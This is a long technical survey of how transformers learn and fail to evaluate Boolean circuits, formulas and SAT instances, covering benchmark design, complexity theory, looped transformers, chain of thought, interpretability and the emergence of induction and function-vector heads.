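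In a Boolean circuit, the output of one gate can be an input to one or more other gates, as long as there are no loops. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the final output, and the width is roughly the number of gates at the same level. A formula is a Boolean circuit in which each gate feeds at most one other gate, so the gates form a tree.

### One instance and its tokens

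Take the inputs x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, and these four gates:

| Gate | Value | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| g1 = x1 AND x2 | 0 | 1 |
| g2 = NOT x3 | 0 | 1 |
| g3 = g1 OR x3 | 1 | 2 |
| out = g3 XOR g2 | 1 | 3 |

The generator writes down the inputs and the gates, leaves out the gates' values, and stops just before the answer:

`x1 = 1 ; x2 = 0 ; x3 = 1 ; g1 = x1 AND x2 ; g2 = NOT x3 ; g3 = g1 OR x3 ; out = g3 XOR g2 ; out =`

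If every name and symbol is one token, the sequence has 37 tokens and the correct next token is 1. The input determines the answer, so the lowest possible loss at that position is 0.

This example is a formula because no gate feeds more than one other gate, although the input x3 feeds two. If the last line were g3 XOR g1, then g1 would feed two gates, and the equivalent formula would have to contain "x1 AND x2" twice. If each of 20 further levels used the result below it twice, the formula would contain the bottom gate about a million times, while the list of gates would grow by only 20 lines.

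The Boolean data in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) are formulas written with seven tokens: two brackets, 0, 1, AND, OR and NOT. Each formula contains its input values, as in ((1 AND 0) OR 1). Every operation has brackets around it, so a model can find the innermost operations by counting brackets. If a circuit is written as a list of named gates, a model instead has to look up the line that defines each name.

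### The generator's settings

Depth and width need separate settings because deeper circuits also tend to be longer. With four gates per level, going from three levels to six increases the number of lines from 12 to 24. Three levels of eight gates also take 24 lines, so comparing this circuit with the six-level one separates the effect of depth from that of length. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, set depth and width independently and generate at least 100 test instances for each combination.

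The mix of gates affects how often the answer is 1. When the inputs are independent fair bits, a tree of only AND gates outputs 1 with probability 1/4 at depth 1, 1/16 at depth 2 and 1/256 at depth 3, while a tree of only XOR gates outputs 1 half the time at any depth.

The order of the lines matters for decoder-only models, in which each position cannot attend to later ones. In the worked example, every gate comes after its inputs, so the model could compute each value as soon as it reaches the end of that line. If the final gate's line came first, the model could not evaluate that gate until it had processed the later lines.

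A generator can also replace the symbols with a story. The model must then understand the wording as well as evaluate the gates, so a wrong answer is harder to interpret. Even a one-digit answer can be scored incorrectly, because models tokenize digits differently. Viakhirev and colleagues tested two language models, Huginn and Ouro, and found that Huginn treats a space and the following digit as one token, while Ouro separates them. An earlier version of their scoring looked for the wrong token in Huginn's output.

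The simplest test set contains new random instances generated with the same settings as the training set. With very small circuits, some of these may repeat training instances, since one AND, OR or XOR gate with two input bits has only 12 possible instances. Other splits withhold particular combinations of gates from training, or test familiar circuits on new inputs. Ito and colleagues test depth generalisation by training on formulas of depth 1 and 2 and testing on 100 formulas at each depth from 3 to 30. Their longest Boolean test formula has 7,441 tokens. A fully balanced tree of depth 30 would have about a billion inputs, so the deepest test formulas must be very unbalanced.

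### Guessing from the final gate

A model may be able to predict a circuit's output without evaluating most of the circuit. Suppose the final gate's two inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. An AND gate then outputs 0 for three of the four input combinations, and an OR gate outputs 1 for three of the four. A model that reads only the type of the final gate can therefore be right 75% of the time for AND and OR, but only 50% of the time for XOR.

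The generator has to balance the answers separately for each type of final gate, because making half of all answers 1 still lets a model beat chance by reading only the gate type. If AND, OR and XOR are equally common as final gates, exactly half of the answers are already 1, yet guessing from the gate type gives an average accuracy of 67%.

Even then, a model can beat chance by evaluating only one of the two branches that lead to the final gate. Suppose the generator balances an AND gate's answers by discarding some instances whose answer is 0. The input pair is then (1, 1) half the time, and each of the other three pairs has probability 1/6. The input from the evaluated branch is 0 a third of the time, in which case the answer must be 0. When that input is 1, guessing 1 is right three times out of four. The overall accuracy is 1/3 + (2/3 × 3/4), or about 83%.

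| Final gate | Type only, fair inputs | Type and one input, fair inputs | Type only, balanced answers | Type and one input, balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND or OR | 75% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| XOR | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

XOR gives no such advantage, but only if its inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If one input were 1 in 90% of cases, a model could evaluate only the other input, answer with the opposite of that input's value, and be right 90% of the time. In the worked example, both inputs to the final XOR depend on x3, so they are not independent. Across the eight possible settings of x1, x2 and x3, the output is 0 only when x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0. A model that always answered 1 would be right on seven of the eight, or 87.5%.

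A benchmark therefore needs baselines measured on its actual instances. Viakhirev and colleagues make half the answers 1 at every combination of depth and width, and compare each model with the better of random guessing and the best constant answer. On such data, always answering 0 or always answering 1 scores 50%, so a score near zero means the model mostly outputs something other than 0 or 1. Balancing by depth and width doesn't by itself prevent a model from guessing the answer from the final gate, so another useful baseline is the best accuracy possible from the last line alone.

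Viakhirev and colleagues also check every instance with code written separately from the generator. They adopted this rule after an error in the generator for another task (computing the parity of a set of answers) gave every small instance the same label.

### NatBool-DAG and irreducible reasoning

In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built NatBool-DAG to test whether language models can reason without writing out intermediate steps. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way links without loops, the same structure as a Boolean circuit. The generator creates a random graph of AND, OR, XOR and NOT gates, gives the nodes random names, and turns the gates into rules in a story. In a medical story, for example, XOR becomes a rule that one condition "is indicated" if a second "contradicts" a third. Every instance comes with a step-by-step solution.

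The benchmark has 9,615 training, 1,849 validation and 1,962 test instances, each requiring 3 to 10 reasoning steps, or "hops". The number of training instances rises with the number of hops, from 469 at 3 hops to 1,886 at 10. All three sets cover the same range of hops, so the standard split does not test depth generalisation.

Li and colleagues say that NatBool-DAG ensures "logical irreducibility", meaning that a model can't skip the intermediate steps by using simple associations. They base this on what they call the order of an interaction. A result has an interaction of order $r$ if it depends on $r$ inputs jointly but is independent of any smaller subset of them. The XOR of four fair bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, has order 4, because any three of the bits give no information about the result. Writing down intermediate results replaces the order-4 interaction with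 steps of order 2.

For a simplified one-layer transformer learning this kind of XOR, the researchers derive that the useful part of the training signal shrinks as $m^{-r}$, where $m$ is the context length and $r$ is the order of the XOR. The number of training examples must then grow roughly as $m^{2(r-1)}$. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a context length of 20 requires 400 examples for order 2 and 64 million for order 4.

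AND and OR gates don't meet this definition of irreducibility, because a single input carries information about the output. An AND gate with fair inputs outputs 1 a quarter of the time, but half the time once one input is known to be 1. A random mix of gates therefore isn't guaranteed to be irreducible. The random names do remove a different shortcut, where a model answers from prior knowledge about the world.

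An example in the paper shows that a random graph can produce a question whose answer doesn't depend on the inputs. The example has seven lab reports and eight rules, and its longest chain has six gates. The question is whether a patient needs urgent surgery, which is true if either of two conditions holds. Each condition is the XOR of a finding with itself, which is always false, so the answer is always false too. A model needs only three of the rules and none of the lab reports to solve it.

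One example doesn't show how common such cases are, but the accuracies Li and colleagues report suggest that the answers may be unevenly split between true and false. Two models of different sizes, trained by different methods, have identical accuracies at all eight difficulty levels, averaging 71.25%. This would happen if both always gave the more common answer, though it could also be a copying error in the table. Readers need the share of true answers at each level to judge such a score. The generator could also screen out questions with a fixed answer by checking every combination of inputs, since seven lab reports allow only 128.

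### Scoring the whole truth table

Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, score a network on every possible input to a Boolean function. A function of $B$ bits has $2^B$ inputs, and the network gets credit only if it is right on all of them. In the worked example, a network that always answers 1 would be right on seven of the eight inputs but get no credit. The standard gets much stricter as the number of bits grows. With ten bits, a network that is right on each input with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, gets all 1,024 right only about 36% of the time.

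The researchers train each network on the same table they use to test it. A perfect score therefore shows that the network can fit the function, possibly by memorising the rows, but not that it can evaluate a new circuit. The researchers also use feed-forward networks instead of transformers. To adapt the method for transformers, one could withhold whole circuits from training, then test the model on every setting of the withheld circuits' inputs.

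The ordinary feed-forward networks got 98.7% to 99.9% of the tables completely right, yet only about 20% of their hidden units took just two values, as a gate does. The researchers argue that this casts doubt on whether the networks reason like Boolean circuits. But a unit that counts how many inputs are 1 would also fail their test, and counting is a valid way to compute XOR.

### What complexity theory predicts

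Complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of the input. Three classes of problem are relevant here:

- TC⁰ contains problems that Boolean circuits of constant depth can solve, if each gate may have any number of inputs and may test whether most of them are 1.
- NC¹ contains problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length.
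- P contains all yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of the input length.

For the first two classes, the number of gates must also grow no faster than a power of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and every problem in NC¹ is also in P.

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that evaluating Boolean circuits is P-complete, and Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating formulas is NC¹-complete. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a simple procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. Formulas are easier because an algorithm can cut a formula's tree near its middle and work on the pieces in parallel, much as in the parsing construction of Jerad and colleagues. Nobody knows a comparable method for general circuits, where many gates may depend on the same result.

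Standard transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in 2023 for transformers whose numerical precision, in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. In 2024 David Chiang extended the result to precision that grows as any fixed power of the input length. These proofs cover models that use ordinary 16-bit numbers, but not models with unlimited precision, in which a single number could store any amount of information.

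If a fixed-depth transformer within these limits could evaluate formulas of every length, then TC⁰ would equal NC¹. If it could evaluate all Boolean circuits, TC⁰ would equal P. Most complexity theorists believe that both equalities are false, which would mean the transformer can do neither task, but nobody has proved this. The conclusion about circuits needs a weaker assumption than the one about formulas, because TC⁰ would have to equal NC¹ if it equaled P. Both conclusions apply only to a model that answers immediately, not to one that writes out intermediate steps or repeats its layers more times for longer inputs.

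These results have little bearing on a benchmark with at most ten hops. A large enough network could store the answers to any finite set of instances. A transformer with enough layers can also evaluate circuits of any fixed depth level by level. Under the stated assumptions, the theorems rule out only a single fixed-depth network that works at every size, and they don't give the size at which a particular model must fail.

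A circuit of depth 30 does not necessarily require 30 layers. A chain of AND gates is equivalent to one AND gate with many inputs, and a model can evaluate a chain of XOR gates by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd. XOR over any number of bits is in TC⁰, so these complexity limits don't prevent a transformer from computing it, but Li, Li and colleagues found it very hard to learn without intermediate steps. When a model fails on circuits of moderate size, the cause may be too little training data or too few layers, and we can't determine which from the complexity classes.

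## What transformers learn from Boolean circuits, and where they fail

A transformer can fail on Boolean circuits because its architecture can't represent the computation, because training didn't find suitable weights, or because the weights it found only work for circuits about as large as those in training. To separate these causes, researchers construct suitable weights by hand, train networks from several random starting points, and test them on deeper circuits.

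### A transformer that simplifies a formula level by level

A looped or universal transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can make more passes for deeper formulas. Ito and colleagues designed one with a single layer and 280 parameters that evaluates any fully bracketed formula of AND, OR and NOT. Each pass replaces the most deeply nested operations with their values, so a formula of depth $d$ takes $d$ passes.

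To find the deepest operations in a formula such as ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the network counts brackets in both directions. At each position, the forward count is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The backward count is the number of closing brackets from that position to the end minus the number of opening ones.

| Token | ( | ( | 1 | OR | 0 | ) | AND | ( | NOT | 0 | ) | ) |
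|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Backward count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The highest count is 2, and the positions where either count reaches 2 form two groups, (1 OR 0) and (NOT 0). Tokens can attend only to others in the same group. Each of the seven symbols has its own entry in the token vectors. At the operator's position, attention adds the vectors of the operator and its inputs, so the sum for (1 OR 0) records one 1, one 0 and one OR.

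The feed-forward block then needs to handle only eight cases: three combinations of inputs for AND, three for OR and two for NOT. It puts the result at the operator's position, and the network blanks out the rest of the group. After one pass the formula is (1 AND 1), and after two it is 1. The network stops because no brackets are left.

Ito and colleagues prove that this works at any depth. They set most of the weights by hand and trained the feed-forward block on the eight cases, although a fixed table would also work. Because the sum doesn't record the order of the inputs, the construction can't handle an operation such as "A implies B", where order matters. It also needs the brackets. A Boolean circuit in which gates share results would first have to be expanded into a formula, which can be far longer.

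### What the trained versions had to learn

Ito and colleagues then trained networks of this design from random weights on all formulas of depth 1 and 2. Training succeeded for nine of ten random seeds, and those nine networks were correct on every test formula, from depth 3 to depth 30. Larger versions, with 924 and 4,416 parameters, were equally accurate on arithmetic modulo 10 and on nested list operations such as finding a maximum.

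These networks had less to learn than readers might infer from the results, because the researchers built in the bracket counts, the grouping, the limits on attention and the stopping rule. The networks had to learn that an opening bracket counts as +1, a closing bracket as −1 and every other symbol as 0. They also had to learn which tokens to combine and what the eight results are. The researchers set the number of training passes to match each formula's depth, and they specified the correct output at every position, not just the final answer.

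They also trained ordinary looped transformers on the same formulas, with three common kinds of positional encoding. Even with the correct number of passes, those that learned the training formulas averaged 98% to 100% accuracy at depth 2 but only 50% to 61% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%. Brackets and looping are therefore not enough for an ordinary transformer to learn the general method from such shallow examples.

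The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the special positional encoding, because the ordinary networks also lacked the attention limits, the rounding of weights and internal values to a few discrete levels, and the rule that leaves tokens outside the deepest brackets unchanged. Adding these features one at a time to an ordinary looped transformer would help separate their effects.

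### More passes and deeper circuits

A looped transformer can use extra computation only if its answers remain reliable when it makes more passes than it did in training. Viakhirev and colleagues tested this with networks of 19 million parameters, which applied the same six layers four times during training. Half of the networks normalised their internal vectors (rescaled them to a standard size) after each pass. Each version was trained with 16 random seeds. The training data were Boolean circuits with four combinations of depth and width, and the table shows the networks' average percentage accuracy on new circuits of those sizes.

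| Passes at test time | 1 | 2 | 4 (as in training) | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised between passes | 49.2 | 71.3 | 96.3 | 77.2 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| Not normalised between passes | 79.0 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 93.2 |

Without normalisation, the vectors grew almost fivefold over the passes. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that the answer settled because each pass changed the larger vectors by a smaller proportion, but they did not measure these changes directly.

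Removing normalisation from a network already trained with it lowered accuracy instead. Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, scored 64% on Boolean circuits with its usual four passes, but zero without normalisation between passes. In the small networks, retraining only the output stage recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, and retraining the last layer of the loop as well recovered all of it. The last layer and the output stage evidently have to be trained for the loop they run in.

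Viakhirev and colleagues also compared three ways of applying 24 layers in training: six layers four times, twelve layers twice, and 24 layers once, as in an ordinary transformer. When each network made eight times as many passes at test time as in training, accuracy was 91%, 92% and 83%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With only six seeds per design, though, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. The gaps were wider when all three networks made 32 passes, with accuracy of 91%, 84% and 49%. But 32 passes is eight times the number in training for the six-layer network and 32 times for the ordinary one, so these gaps may not reflect a benefit of looping.

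A network that tolerates extra passes may still fail on deeper problems. Viakhirev and colleagues tested greater depth on another task, in which the network follows a chain of pointers through a list. Networks trained to follow one pointer were right at most 3% of the time when they had to follow two, three or four, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and more passes did not help. Ito and colleagues trained their networks on two depths, with the number of passes matched to each, so the training data contained more evidence that deeper problems need more steps. No one has tested whether that would be enough for the pointer task.

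### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model can also do more computation by writing intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input, so later passes through the layers can build on it. For the four-gate example in the previous section, a model could write "g1 = 0 ; g2 = 0 ; g3 = 1 ; out = 1". At each step it only has to look up one or two values and apply one gate, so a deeper circuit requires more written steps but not more layers.

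*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that transformers of fixed depth can simulate any Boolean circuit in this way. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) notes that the proof stores the circuit in the positional encoding. The proof therefore shows what a transformer can represent, not that a single trained transformer can read and evaluate any circuit. In Li and colleagues' experiments on evaluating circuits, writing intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for transformers with few layers.

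Pan and colleagues applied the same idea to a harder problem, satisfiability (SAT). The model has to decide whether any inputs make a formula true, rather than evaluate the formula for given inputs. They used 3-SAT, where a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three terms with OR, and each term is a variable or its negation.

The hand-designed transformer has seven layers. It writes down a guess for one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. Suppose one clause is (x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3), and the model has set x1 to false and x2 to true. The first two terms are then false, so x3 must be true.

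To find such deductions, the transformer represents each clause as a vector with one entry for every variable and one for every negation. It takes the dot product of this vector and a second one that marks which variables and negations are not yet false. The result is the number of terms in the clause that could still be true. Zero means a contradiction, and one means the remaining term has to be true. Attention does this for every clause at once.

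The proof allows up to about 42 million written steps for 20 variables, but no test formula needed more than about 500. Pan and colleagues wrote a tool that converts the design into transformer weights, and the resulting model was right on every test formula with 4 to 20 variables.

### Learning to solve SAT from worked solutions

Pan and colleagues also trained transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters to solve SAT. Each training set contained 500,000 formulas with worked solutions, and the formulas in a set had either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables.

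Random formulas with few clauses per variable usually have a solution, and those with many usually don't, so a model could have predicted the answer from the number of clauses. The researchers therefore kept the ratio of clauses to variables close to 4.26, where the two outcomes are about equally likely. One of their datasets also paired formulas that differed in a single term, only one of which had a solution, making simple statistics almost useless for telling them apart.

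On formulas with a number of variables seen in training, the models answered correctly at least 99% of the time, even when the test formulas were generated differently from the training formulas. Between 86% and 99% of the written solutions were also correct at every step. This is strong evidence that the models had learned a working procedure for formulas of those sizes.

Accuracy fell sharply when formulas had more variables than those in training. Pan and colleagues see this as consistent with their theory that more variables require a larger transformer. But their hand-designed model handles formulas with 4 to 20 variables using one set of weights, so the theory doesn't explain why a trained model should fail just beyond its training range. Unfamiliar variable names can't explain it either, because they shuffled the names so that all 20 appeared in training. The models may have learned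 a procedure tied to the lengths of the formulas and solutions they had seen.

### Shortcuts in logic puzzles

Other networks have learned to predict answers from statistical clues. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, gave BERT lists of facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C", and asked whether a statement followed from them. BERT was almost perfect on new puzzles generated the same way as its training puzzles, but did much worse on the same kind of puzzle generated differently. The researchers also showed that BERT could represent the correct method with suitable weights.

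Some of these clues come from the logic itself. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a statement is more likely to follow from a long list of rules than from a short one. A network can therefore do better than chance by estimating the number of rules. Researchers can rebalance the data to remove this clue, but others remain, and Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all of them at once is infeasible.

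Pan and colleagues' models did transfer between formulas generated in different ways. They were trained on worked solutions and wrote out their deductions, while BERT had to answer in a single pass. This probably helped, but the tasks and models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written steps.

### Applying NOT to an unfamiliar operation

New combinations of familiar operations can be difficult even when formulas are short. Langedijk and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.8 million parameters to find values for up to five variables that make a formula true. They solved 94% of new formulas from the training distribution, but only 66% of longer ones. Positional encodings based on the formula's tree raised accuracy on the longer formulas to 77%.

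The researchers then made seven versions of the training data, each missing one pattern. The transformers handled some of the missing patterns well, such as applying NOT to the variable b after training only on examples that applied it to other variables. But they failed when the training data never applied NOT directly to one of the operations AND, OR and XOR, even though it still applied NOT to the other two. They seem to have learned a separate version of NOT for each operation instead of one general rule.

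One transformer that had never seen NOT applied to OR was given the formula NOT (a OR b). It answered that a should be true and b false, which makes the formula false. In many other cases, the transformers answered as if the NOT were not there. Tree-based encodings and replacing the part that reads the formula with a recurrent network both helped with NOT applied to AND and XOR. None of the designs solved even the simplest cases of NOT applied to OR.

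Some of the three failures are more informative than others because the formulas differ in how easy they are to guess. With two variables, NOT (a AND b) is true for three of the four possible settings, while NOT (a OR b) is true for only one, so lucky guesses may explain part of the difference between them. Networks trained on all the patterns scored at least 97.5% on a set of short formulas that included these cases, so the difficulty is in generalising to a combination missing from training rather than in learning NOT.

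### Inside pretrained models

The networks that failed were small, trained from scratch on a single task, and often had to answer without writing intermediate steps. These failures therefore don't establish limits for large pretrained models, especially those trained to reason at length before answering. Studies of smaller pretrained models do provide some evidence about how those models process Boolean expressions.

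In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) gave phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, three solved examples followed by a short expression to evaluate directly. Sun estimated how much ablating each connection between parts of the model would change its performance, ranked the connections by importance, and compared the rankings for different types of expression. A high correlation between two rankings suggests that the model uses the same parts for both types, a consistency Sun calls "circuit stability".

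If an expression contains only NOT and a truth value, adding brackets doesn't change its meaning. For example, "not not True" and "not (not (True))" are both true. But adding them reduced phi-1.5's performance by 40%, and the model relied on significantly different connections. Sun concludes that the model did not apply a consistent method to the two forms.

Brackets can matter when an expression also contains AND. For instance, "(not False) and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. Phi-1.5 again relied on different connections for expressions with and without brackets, but this time its performance held up. A change in the parts a model uses is therefore not a sign of failure by itself, because the task may call for a different computation. Sun's results are also only correlational, because he did not alter the model's consistency to measure the effect on its answers.

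*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it evaluated Boolean expressions, writing out its steps. Only 0.2% of those steps were wrong. If errors were independent, a 100-step solution would have no errors about 82% of the time.

To look for signs of an error inside the model, the researchers replaced its feed-forward blocks with transcoders. These are networks trained to reproduce each block's output using only a few active units, which makes the computation easier to trace. For each written step, the researchers mapped how the active units influenced one another and the output. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from properties of this map, such as the number of active units and how densely they were connected.

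Given one wrong and one correct Boolean step, the classifier gave the wrong step the higher error score about 76% of the time. The best method based on the model's outputs or ordinary internal vectors did so 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On arithmetic, the classifier reached 92%. The signs of an error differed between tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that they could correct faulty reasoning by changing individual units, which is causal evidence that at least some of these signs affect the reasoning.

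The classifier is still far from useful for finding mistakes in Boolean reasoning. Catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean also flagging 79% of the correct ones. In 100,000 steps with 200 errors, it would flag about 79,000 correct steps to find 190 wrong ones.

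## Checking synthetic findings against models trained on text

Most of the mechanisms described so far come from small models trained on synthetic data. To find out which results carry over to text, researchers have measured when induction heads form in language models and removed heads to see which abilities decline. They have also tested language models on grammar and compared network designs first on artificial tasks and then on text.

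### When induction heads emerge

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences processed before each weight update) and the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). They also examined six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family with saved copies from very early in training. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and noted the update at which it began to rise steeply.

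A formula with only two variables predicts that update, $U$, from the batch size $B$ and the context size $C$:

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, $B^{0.37}$ is 2.79, $C^{0.62}$ is 73.5 and $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000, so the formula predicts that induction heads emerge after about 2,800 updates. At 16,384 tokens per update, that is about 46 million tokens. In three runs with different random seeds, induction heads emerged after about 3,200 updates on average, roughly 15% later than predicted.

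Doubling the batch size reduces the predicted number of updates before induction heads emerge by 23%, but increases the number of tokens processed by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces the updates by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%.

Across 35 models, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates how well the formula works, because both numbers are calculated by multiplying the number of updates by the batch and context sizes. A harder test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. In that test, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

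Model size had no measurable effect on the number of updates needed. When the researchers added it to the formula, its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A model ten times as large might need anywhere from about a quarter fewer updates to a third more. All the models with more than 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch and context size, so the exponents for batch and context size come from the smaller models. Nobody has checked them separately for larger ones.

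The effect of context size seems to conflict with the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs in the context. A longer context only adds distractors in their task, but in text it also adds tokens to each update and makes repeated phrases more common. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right token. They expect both benefits to level off, and in one series of runs the heads seemed to emerge later at the largest context sizes. If this explanation is right, the formula applies only up to some context size, and Muşat and colleagues' theory could still describe the part of the delay that comes from distractors.

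### How much repetition is enough

Induction heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. At those lengths, more than 95% of text samples contained no repeated pair of neighbouring tokens. To separate repetition from length, the researchers kept the context at 64 tokens and chose text samples with or without repeated pairs. When only 30% of the samples contained a repeated pair, no induction head formed. With more repetition, the heads became stronger and developed faster once they had emerged, but when they emerged during training didn't clearly change.

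They then measured repetition with two quantities. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the proportion of those repeats that are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats, so the frequency is 1/3. Of those three, only the last "the" is followed by a word that followed it earlier, "cat", so the reliability is also 1/3.

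To vary these quantities independently, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the pair statistics of English and trained 60 small models, each with a different combination. They summarised the results with a boundary between data that produce induction heads and data that don't:

$$P_B=0.156\times P_A^{-0.378},$$

where $P_A$ is the frequency and $P_B$ is the reliability needed at that frequency. At the boundary, the predicted prefix-matching score of the best head is 0.5.

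| Frequency of repeated tokens | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability needed | 89% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 10% and the reliability 90%, but not when these values were swapped, although both combinations contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because a model that always copied would be right 90% of the time in the first case and only 10% in the second.

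The boundary doesn't work as a threshold for real text. In 64-token samples of the web text used for training, the average frequency is 17% and the average reliability is 7%. The boundary requires a reliability of about 30% at that frequency, yet models trained on 64-token samples did form induction heads. This is probably because the averages hide large differences between words. When the first half of a surname is repeated, the second half usually follows, but a repeated "the" can precede almost anything. In the generated text, every repeated token had the same reliability, and Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be a sensible model of natural language. They also imposed the repetition only on the second half of each sequence, so an exact comparison is difficult.

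A third experiment used nine artificial languages. In some, the next token depended on the current one. Some also had categories of tokens that behave alike, and token frequencies followed a uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian distribution. None of these properties alone produced induction heads. When repetition had a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, close to the boundary, the heads formed only in the language with a Zipfian distribution, categories and dependence between neighbours. When repetition was very common and reliable, the distribution and the categories no longer mattered.

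These experiments support the finding from image-label tasks that bursty data favour copying from context. They also suggest that a Zipfian distribution helps, but only in borderline cases. They don't test whether a language model learns the parts of an induction head in the order that Muşat and colleagues derived, or whether a larger vocabulary makes the heads form later, as more labels did in Singh and colleagues' experiments. They also don't measure memorised associations, so they can't show whether, in models trained on text, memorising competes with copying or eventually replaces it.

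### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Even if induction heads form in language models as expected, they may not produce the abilities people associate with in-context learning. The best known of these is few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model completes a new one.

Some attention heads appear to carry a summary of the task itself, called a function vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) calculates this vector by adding the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token of a prompt $p$ that contains examples. It then tests the vector by adding it to the residual stream $h$ while the model processes a prompt without examples:

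$$v(p)=\sum_{a} a(p),\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,v(p).$$

Here $a(p)$ is the output of head $a$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. If the vector represents the task, adding it should make the model perform the task without examples. According to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), for instance, adding the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models of up to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the task was no longer clear, and replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. A head scored high if this raised the probability of the right answer. They selected induction heads by prefix-matching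 score.

Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly separate but related groups. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, the top function vector heads also had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, so removing the heads with the highest induction scores can remove some function vector heads too.

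Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function vector heads, and also did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still lowered it considerably, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

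The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads, although the gap between the two effects shrank in larger models. These results are consistent with the evidence that induction heads help models use earlier text, but they don't show that the same heads let a model learn a new task from examples.

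The difference between the tasks helps explain this. In the image-label experiments, the correct label was in the context, so copying it was enough. In Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot tests, the correct answer did not appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies tokens couldn't have supplied it.

Other researchers have found a larger role for induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a few induction heads from models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to nearly random, and on language tasks the models gained little from the examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier experiments of this kind credited induction heads with an effect that came from heads with both functions. But their own method excludes those heads, so it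 doesn't show whether copying is part of what makes those heads useful.

Induction may also matter earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads through training and found that many induction heads became function vector heads, while none changed the other way. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a related mechanism, using prompts where every sum is too large by one, such as 2 + 2 = 5. After 16 examples, the language model answered 86% of new sums by the same rule. The heads that made this possible were arranged much like an induction head, but they passed on the operation "add one" instead of a token. Each head contributed a different part of the operation. Three other language models showed signs of the same mechanism. The two-step design known from synthetic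 data may therefore also work with content more abstract than tokens.

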